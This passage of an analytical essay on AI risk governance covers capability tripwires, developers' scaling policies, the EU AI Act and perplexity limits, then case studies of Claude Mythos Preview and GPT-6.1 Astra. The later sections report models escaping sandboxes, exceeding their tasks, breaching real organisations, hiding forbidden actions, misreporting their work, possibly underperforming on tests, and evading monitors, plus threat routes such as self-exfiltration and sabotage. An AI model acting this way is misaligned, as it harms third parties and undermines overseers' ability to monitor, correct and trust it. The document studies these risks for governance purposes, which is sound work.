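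If the company could never pay more than $500 million in compensation, and considered only its own losses, it would accept any q up to about 17%. People in the region would bear the rest of the risk, which is a reason for someone other than the company to set the standard.

### Tripwires

A developer that works out its standard after discovering a dangerous capability will be under commercial pressure to choose a lenient one. An *if-then commitment* is meant to set the standard in advance. The developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain precautions will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must first ensure that consumers can't easily get it to do so.

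Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the capability in the "if" part a *tripwire*. He proposes that a good tripwire should have a plausible connection to a serious threat, call for precautions that are hard to put in place, guide the design of tests, and be something AI might achieve fairly soon. The possible damage should also be very large, so he looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion.

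Karnofsky suggested six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly improving such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws
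- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

None of these mentions what the model tends to do. But crossing a tripwire triggers precautions, not necessarily a ban, and models below it can go ahead. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks along these lines.

Karnofsky also pointed out that most evaluations at the time were much easier than causing a catastrophe, so a model that passed them might still be unable to cause one. He proposed designing *limit evaluations*, the hardest tests that could in principle guide a decision. For example, a model might be asked to walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. Most of the time, developers would run cheaper tests, chosen so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the limit evaluation.

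The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues resembled a limit evaluation, and its result was less alarming than the models' scores on written tests. A developer relying only on those tests might have refused biologists' legitimate questions for little gain in safety. But the models were out of date by the time the results appeared, and a developer that waited for every such trial would often decide too late.

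Companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them, and Karnofsky openly described the process as making educated guesses and refining them. He left aside the question of who would enforce the commitments.

### The developers' own thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a stated level of capability that triggers specified precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

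In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself with the right equipment.

A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Safeguards during development make sense because someone could steal the model, or it could escape, before any customer has used it.

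Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the first for help with known weapons and the second for help with new ones. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the first threshold now calls for a fairly high level of protection on essentially all of Anthropic's new models. Anthropic aims to make a strong argument that its models won't make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

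Anthropic's new policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI treats them as one of its main categories. The same skill at breaking into computers can therefore trigger formal precautions at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. Anthropic can still restrict a model because of its cyber skills, but it has no published threshold that outsiders can hold it to.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

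Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a pledge, included in earlier versions, to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. The company still plans to hold back if it has a significant lead, and to match competitors that have strong safety measures.

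Whether this argument is right depends on what the competitors do. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful developer pauses, its customers and staff may move to the careless one. The pause makes things worse if the careless developer's risk rises to 5%, but helps if it rises only to 3.5%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

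Every developer can also make the same argument. If they all do, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. Jervis described this kind of trap between states. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the new policy. By thezvi's account, Karnofsky thinks the policy still serves the original goals of pushing Anthropic to improve its precautions, trying out practices and building agreement about the risks. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that the old levels were useful to outsiders mainly because they constrained Anthropic. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish a safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months, but it decides for itself whether its arguments are good enough.

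Amodei had acknowledged this weakness before the change. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024) reports him saying that nothing really verified that companies were following their safety plans: "They just said they will." A pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives other people little protection, though after the withdrawal they at least know that they can't rely on it.

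### The European Union's classification

The EU's AI Act has a threshold that developers can't withdraw. The Act can class a general-purpose model as posing *systemic risk* even if the model hasn't harmed anyone. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

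The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate of this number is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training one with 120 billion weights on the same number of tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

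Once a model is in this class, its developer must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure, and developers can estimate it before training starts. But it doesn't directly measure ability. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and a model can also do better with more computing time for each answer. So the presumption will cover some models that aren't very dangerous and miss some that are. This is tolerable because the main consequence is a duty to test and report. A ban with such a crude trigger would be much harder to defend.

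### What a safety case has to show

A threshold determines when a developer needs more evidence, but not how much is enough. A safety case, the structured argument introduced earlier, is a way to decide that for a particular use. To connect its system to the grid, the electricity company would have to describe what the system is allowed to do there, list the ways it could contribute to mass harm, and show why each is unlikely enough. It would also have to say which changes would invalidate the case, such as retraining the system or giving it access to another network.

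For each route to harm, the company could argue that the system can't cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the system wouldn't try and would refuse anyone who asked. The first argument is the simplest because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Once a system crosses the relevant capability threshold, the company can no longer make that argument. This is the clearest way an unused capability changes a safety judgement, because the company now needs evidence about safeguards or about how the system tends to behave.

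The company might hope to multiply the chances that its two remaining protections fail. If there is a 2.2% chance that the system is disposed to cause harm and a 5% chance that the safeguards would fail, the combined chance is about 0.1%. But a system that can hide harmful aims may also be good at getting past safeguards, so the company would have to test its safeguards against a system that was trying to defeat them.

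Someone also has to judge the safety case for an AI model. As thezvi points out, a developer that badly wants to release a model can always write an argument that it finds convincing. The case would be more credible if an outsider could reject it, as regulators can in nuclear power and aviation.

### A common limit based on predicting text

All these thresholds, except the EU's presumption, depend on someone finding the dangerous capability first. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure that might warn of undiscovered capabilities. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposes that developers agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within it until they get better at understanding and monitoring their models.

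Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and n the number of tokens. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A lower score means better predictions. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69 and its perplexity would be 2, the same as choosing between two equally likely tokens.

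Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code, measured before the training that teaches a model to reason and follow instructions. The perplexities below are correct only if he used natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
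| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Range not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

He says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. That is the best argument for the proposal, because if important new abilities keep appearing as perplexity falls, a limit could stop developers from building a model with a dangerous skill before anyone knows to test for it. He also thinks AI could start finding major improvements in this stage of training as soon as 2027, and that research on monitoring may not keep up.

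The relationship is weaker than it looks in the table. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a response to the essay, thezvi points out that almost everything about AI has been improving at once, so the scores and the skills could rise together without one causing the other. Even if the relationship holds, we can't tell from perplexity whether the next skill will be designing vaccines or attacking power grids.

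Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because models divide text into tokens in different ways. A model that uses shorter tokens makes more predictions, each of which is usually easier. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes of text, and another scores 0.65 with tokens that average three. Converting each score to bits and dividing by the average number of bytes per token gives about 0.29 bits per byte for the first model and 0.31 for the second, so the first predicts better despite its worse score.

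Even with this correction, scores would depend on each company's training data, because a model that has seen a lot of code like OpenAI's will do better on OpenAI's test. Microsoft's score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is comparable only because Microsoft used the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data. A common limit would need a shared set of test documents that no company had trained on, and keeping those documents secret would be difficult if every company had to run the test.

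A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect some of the largest gains in capability. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their scores. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show very little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Part of that comparison may be unreliable because OpenAI changed how its models divide text. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have built most of its reasoning models without reaching the limit.

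For these reasons, perplexity would work better as an additional trigger than as a replacement for dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers could stop for further checks when a model either crossed the perplexity limit or showed a dangerous skill.

Nobody has yet said what the limit should be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new capabilities may appear, not the limit Pachocki wants. One example he gives of what might allow developers to go further is a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Choosing the number may become harder over time, because he expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the best possible predictions.

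### Limits on a perfectly aligned system

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, even if developers align it perfectly, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and suggest basing the first of these tests on how well people can monitor a model.

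Most thresholds exist to guard against misuse or misalignment, but Altman and Brockman think a reason for limits would remain if both problems were solved. An obvious objection is that a perfectly aligned system would want people to stay in control, so it would stop if told to. Pettit could reply that people would then have control only because the system allowed it. A practical reply is that people who couldn't understand the system couldn't check whether it was perfectly aligned. The practical reply is more persuasive because it doesn't require accepting Pettit's account of freedom.

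The proposed limits still depend on evidence about the system. They could rise as people become more confident in safety and alignment techniques, and as human abilities grow. This makes the proposal a version of the third rule, in which even very good evidence justifies only the next step up, not an unlimited increase.

If the limits were too low, much of the harm would fall on patients and scientists, and Altman and Brockman themselves emphasise AI's contributions to discovery and to defence against cyberattacks. A developer that was the only one to accept limits could also fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards. That is a good argument for a shared rule, but any company could also use it to avoid acting first.

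OpenAI's proposal leaves out much of what a rule would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also lacks a way to compare AI with people. Perplexity on OpenAI's code, which measures how well a model predicts that code, can't easily provide one because human intelligence isn't measured that way.

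### Amodei's proposals for legislation

On the same day, Amodei called for laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts from the view that the risk from AI is not a fixed probability but depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them, his five principles would apply only to companies developing the most advanced models:

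- Companies would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.
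- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The last principle is the third rule in legal form. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power. Anthropic had proposed in June that a computing threshold decide which models need mandatory testing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO Amodei seeks tougher AI rules*. The two ideas are compatible because computing power is good enough for deciding which models to test, while blocking a model calls for evidence about what it can do. Amodei's essay leaves the values of the capability thresholds to a qualified agency.

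The waiting period shows why Amodei wants a law, since few companies would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days (about nine to thirteen weeks) if their rivals didn't have to. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as saying that a six-week delay is very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least that long. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself for now. A US law would remove the disadvantage against US rivals but not Chinese ones, so Amodei combines it with tighter export controls on advanced chips.

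Some critics think the proposals are too weak. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but suspects that an unwilling company could satisfy any such requirement on paper. He adds that the major companies already test their models before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

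The Blaze objects that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors can. Limiting the law to frontier companies would protect small firms at first, but a newcomer would still face the full cost once it reached the frontier.

Giving regulators the power to block models would also change which mistakes are likely. A company gets much of the profit from releasing a model, and other people bear much of the harm if the release goes badly, so the company will tend to release too early. An official may lose her job if she approves a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will blame her if blocking a model delays a cure by two years, so she will tend to block too much. A law could reduce excessive blocking by requiring her to say publicly what evidence would change her decision and to review each refusal by a fixed date.

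## Two decisions of 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model they could have sold. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, although it considered the model better behaved than any it had released. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model behaved worse than its predecessor.

### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

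Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. In the system card, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic says it was worried enough to spend 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

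On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that the group included more than 40 organisations, and that Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release similarly powerful models within 6 to 18 months. The restriction therefore gave defenders a head start, whose value depends on how many flaws they can fix before attackers get a comparable model.

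Anthropic was worried about people misusing Mythos Preview, not about what the model might do by itself. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, whose rate was already very low. But anyone who did get past the refusals would have help from a much more capable model, so the expected harm could still be higher.

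Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require the restriction.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic also had to consider what the model might do when nobody was misusing it. It calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on nearly every measure it has, but says the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released. It explains how both can be true by comparing two mountaineering guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but her clients may be in more danger because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote and dangerous places.

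Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier in the same way:

- When it acts on a bad intention or a dangerous misunderstanding, it can do more harm.
- It often completes tasks in ways that users wouldn't expect, so a casual look at its work tells them less.
- People give it more independence and more access, and they check it less.

People check the model less because it is skilled, but they don't have to. Suppose a new model takes reckless actions half as often per task as the old one, but people give it five times as many tasks without supervision. It will then take two and a half times as many unsupervised reckless actions. If people supervised it as closely as the old model, it would take fewer than that model did, though each one might still do more damage.

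The mountain guide analogy gives some support to judging an AI system by its conduct. Nobody bans a good guide from the mountains, and on any given route her clients are safer with her than with a novice. But a guide can't take clients up a mountain they refuse to climb, whereas a model that is good at breaking into computers can sometimes give itself access that nobody granted, as early versions of Mythos Preview did several times.

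### What the early versions did

In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher running the test. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

When a researcher asked another early version to stop one evaluation, it stopped all similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In a third case, an early version published an employee's technical material against the employee's wishes.

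In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions also did something they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. One accidentally got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during such episodes and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion.

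Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions, and adjusted the training several times in response. It says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, but has not shown the same kinds of severe misbehaviour. It urges its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

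These incidents surprised Anthropic. They happened during long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests could not easily reproduce. Anthropic admits that it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to staff. Yet all versions looked less risky than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated a model's propensities. Those assessments may well have ranked the models' propensities correctly, but they did little to help Anthropic predict what the new model would do with greater skill and more access.

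### Would it try, and would it succeed?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside the system card, estimates only the risk from misalignment, not from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. It separately assesses two factors from the risk formula: whether the model would attempt harm, and whether an attempt would succeed despite the safeguards.

The harms in question are mostly indirect. Anthropic looks at actions inside the company that could make a later catastrophe more likely, and concentrates on six:

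- doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways
- sabotaging a few important pieces of safety research
- leaving weaknesses in the company's code for later models to exploit
- corrupting the data that will train later models
- copying itself to an outside computer and operating independently
- running an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to do all the necessary tasks if it has enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again, but doubts that it could do them secretly and reliably. In one test, models had to complete a secret side task while working on something else. Mythos Preview did this undetected about 3.8% of the time in cases with long written reasoning, compared with about 0% for previous models. Anthropic would probably catch a saboteur with a success rate that low before it achieved much,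 provided that staff acted on the first detection.

Anthropic has "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six actions, which is less than it had for earlier models. One reason is that the model is better at some kinds of concealment, so its good conduct is weaker evidence. The other is that it tends to work around obstacles. For example, it might start an unmonitored copy of itself only to get past a limit on its permissions.

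Anthropic relies heavily on after-the-fact monitoring of the model's work to stop an attempt. This works better against slow sabotage, which staff can often reverse, than against actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic knows of weaknesses in its monitors but thinks the model is unlikely to exploit them, because the model has no information about them and gets no feedback on what works.

For each of the six actions, Anthropic lists the factors that reduce the risk and rates how much each one helps. It rates 11 of the 21 factors as moderate, 10 as weak and none as strong. It concludes that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

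Many of these protections depend on the model being bad at keeping secrets, so an improvement in that skill could weaken several at once. Misuse and misalignment may also overlap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* warns that unauthorised users could gain access to the model and cause a loss of control, deliberately or by accident.

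### The record of earlier models

Part of Anthropic's confidence comes from experience with its earlier models. They were used extensively, and Anthropic saw no warning signs that any of them were pursuing dangerous goals. It believes they weren't good enough at concealment to hide such goals reliably through so much use. It infers that its way of developing models tends not to produce dangerous goals, which is some evidence about the next model too.

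This argument is reasonable because it treats the conduct of different models as evidence about the process that made them. But Anthropic gives it less weight than it used to, because the capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is larger than the gaps between previous releases.

Anthropic also admits an exception, much like the patient system in the treacherous turn. A model with dangerous goals might decide never to risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, even after public release. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that Opus 4.6 or any less capable model adopted this strategy, because it would have expected to see some intermediate failures first and because it is reassured by its limited examination of recent models' internal workings.

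That answer doesn't cover Mythos Preview, which is more capable. For that model, Anthropic relies more on its tests of concealment and on watching the model do real work inside the company. Anthropic did not give the model extra training to bring out its best performance on the concealment tests, so it can't rule out that the model deliberately underperformed, especially since the model can probably tell that it is being tested.

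### The errors that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic generally avoids rewarding or penalising a model for its written reasoning. A model trained that way might learn to write whatever scored well, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions. But a technical error gave the software that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of the episodes of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for its results.

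Anthropic doesn't know how much difference this error made, but says it could have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without revealing its reasoning. The same error affected its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so it may weaken two parts of the safety argument: the evidence from Mythos Preview's reasoning and the reassuring record of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also tested a key part of the system that monitors for cheating during training. That part reliably detected about 90% of the kinds of cheating that Anthropic tried. Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview up to 50 attempts to rewrite examples of cheating so that the monitor would miss them, and let it see the monitor's reasoning between rounds. The rewrites lowered about 40% of the tested examples below the level that would count as a severe problem. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard, because the company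 doesn't train the model to beat the monitor.

Anthropic judges that its own errors don't pose significant safety risks at this level of capability, but says the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. It expects a much more capable model with similar propensities to carry more risk, so its precautions would have to improve faster just to keep the risk low. Anthropic rated a successor, Claude Mythos 5, slightly behind Mythos Preview in its alignment tests.

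All of this is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. Admitting embarrassing errors makes the assessment more credible, but the company chose the tests, decided what "very low" meant and redacted parts of the public version.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. The public account comes mainly from The Wall Street Journal, which spoke to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites The New York Times for the similar claim that the model did not meet safety standards.

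The tests reportedly found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in the previous model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

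Jain said GPT-6.1 showed less "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. This improvement may be related to the failures, since a model that keeps trying has more chances to push past a limit, but this is speculation. The press accounts give no rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was much or only slightly worse than its predecessor.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for future versions of GPT-6. That could fix the faults if they came from the later stages of training, but OpenAI would need to check that the new training hadn't merely taught the model to hide them.

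### Two models with Critical skills, or close to them

OpenAI's reasons are clearer from how it handled the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed that model's release in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had a Critical capability. OpenAI later concluded that it did, and released the model in September with additional safeguards. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

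| | Conduct compared with predecessor | Role of capability | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Better | Main reason for limiting access | Released to selected partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | Better | Reason for delay and extra safeguards | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse | Not the stated reason | Shelved |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had a Critical cyber capability, and then held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its conduct. If OpenAI had decided on capability alone, it would not have released GPT-6 Astra either. This is good evidence that a developer can take capability seriously and still base its release decisions on conduct.

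Capability still mattered indirectly, however. Companies released early chatbots that also gave false accounts of what they had done, because a chatbot that only writes text can do little damage by exceeding its instructions. OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 to complete complicated tasks with less human help. The more such a model can do without supervision, the more it matters that it stays within its task and reports truthfully.

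OpenAI also had stronger evidence against GPT-6.1 than it had in favour of GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that a model can behave better in tests while becoming harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra might therefore have done well partly because it recognised the tests. GPT-6.1's failures are harder to explain away, since a model hiding bad propensities would have tried to pass.

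### The incidents of summer 2026

By the time OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, both companies' models had broken into real organisations. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

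Asianet Newsable reports that later investigations found similar attempts to gain unauthorised access to United Nations and Australian government systems. OpenAI introduced monitoring designed to flag unusual behaviour within 15 minutes. It also paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

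AISI has tested for similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, because completing an attack takes both an attempt and the skill to finish. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 38% of runs and finished one attempt in six, while Astra attempted one in 35% of runs and finished five attempts in six. These figures are invented, but they would produce the reported results even though Astra attempted slightly fewer attacks. In that case Astra, like the experienced guide, would behave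 better but with worse consequences. Astra may instead have attempted more attacks, and we can't tell from the completion rates alone which explanation is right.

### Malign aims or pursuit of a task?

METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes OpenAI's earlier account, in which its models broke in to cheat on the evaluation. The two explanations differ about what the agents were looking for, but in both the agents were pursuing a task, not trying to harm Hugging Face. Anthropic is similarly "fairly confident" that the early versions of Mythos Preview were trying to complete their tasks by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal.

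Some of the evidence for these explanations comes from the models' written reasoning. Anthropic says it has little confidence that any frontier model's written reasoning is complete and accurate. It makes the weaker claim that if a model needs long, step-by-step reasoning to plan something, the plan will probably appear in what it writes. A simple bad intention might not appear, because it doesn't require that kind of reasoning.

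If the explanations are right, people who fear capability don't need to show that an AI system is malicious. According to the argument from capability, misalignment could lead a system to attempt harm, and in these incidents systems did take harmful actions while pursuing an assigned task. With less skill, they would have failed to break in. But the incidents don't look much like a treacherous turn.

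The lack of malice helps the other side less than it might seem to. An employee who broke into another company to get a better exam result would probably lose her job, and saying she meant no harm wouldn't restore her access. By ordinary human standards, these systems behaved badly. Someone who judges AI by conduct should therefore accept restrictions on them, but maintain that the incidents don't justify the same restrictions on systems that have done nothing similar.

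An agent may also do less damage because it is pursuing a task. An agent trying to improve its score has no obvious reason to continue once it succeeds, and the reported consequences of that summer's incidents fell far short of mass harm. But the damage depends on the task and on what the agent can reach. If the electricity company rewarded its system for reducing reported faults, the system might disable the equipment that reports them. A hospital could then lose power because nobody knew that a substation was failing, even though the system had no aim involving the hospital.

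### Fears about models that stay inside the companies

On 24 November, Axios reported on staff fears at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the report, saying that employees were debating whether the companies should restrict future frontier models to internal use, and whether to continue training new models at all. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

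The sources had two main concerns. One was that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the way it earns rewards, including by bypassing safety restrictions. The other was that some advanced internal models reportedly concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. IBTimes UK says the sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or at times impossible to control. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones.

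The report doesn't name the employees, so readers can't check what they worked on or what they saw firsthand. Two dozen people are a small share of the two companies' staff, and worried employees may be more willing than others to speak to a journalist. The report is therefore good evidence that some insiders are seriously worried, but poor evidence of how common that view is or how dangerous the models are. Its claims about concealment are more credible because both companies have published related findings about their models.

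OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Anthropic's risk report supports that reply. All six actions it examined would happen through the company's internal use of Mythos Preview. Keeping the model from the public made misuse harder but did little to prevent those actions. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also using Model 2 heavily inside the company for coding, data generation and work as an agent, though it had no plans to release the model.

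An internal model can have more dangerous access than a public one, because it may work on its successors' code and training data. According to Business Standard, Amodei says the systems whose autonomy may need limits include those that help develop more capable versions of themselves. Outsiders also learn less about an internal model because they can't use it and report problems. Anthropic staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April, so the 24-hour review before internal use came at a more important moment than any check before release.
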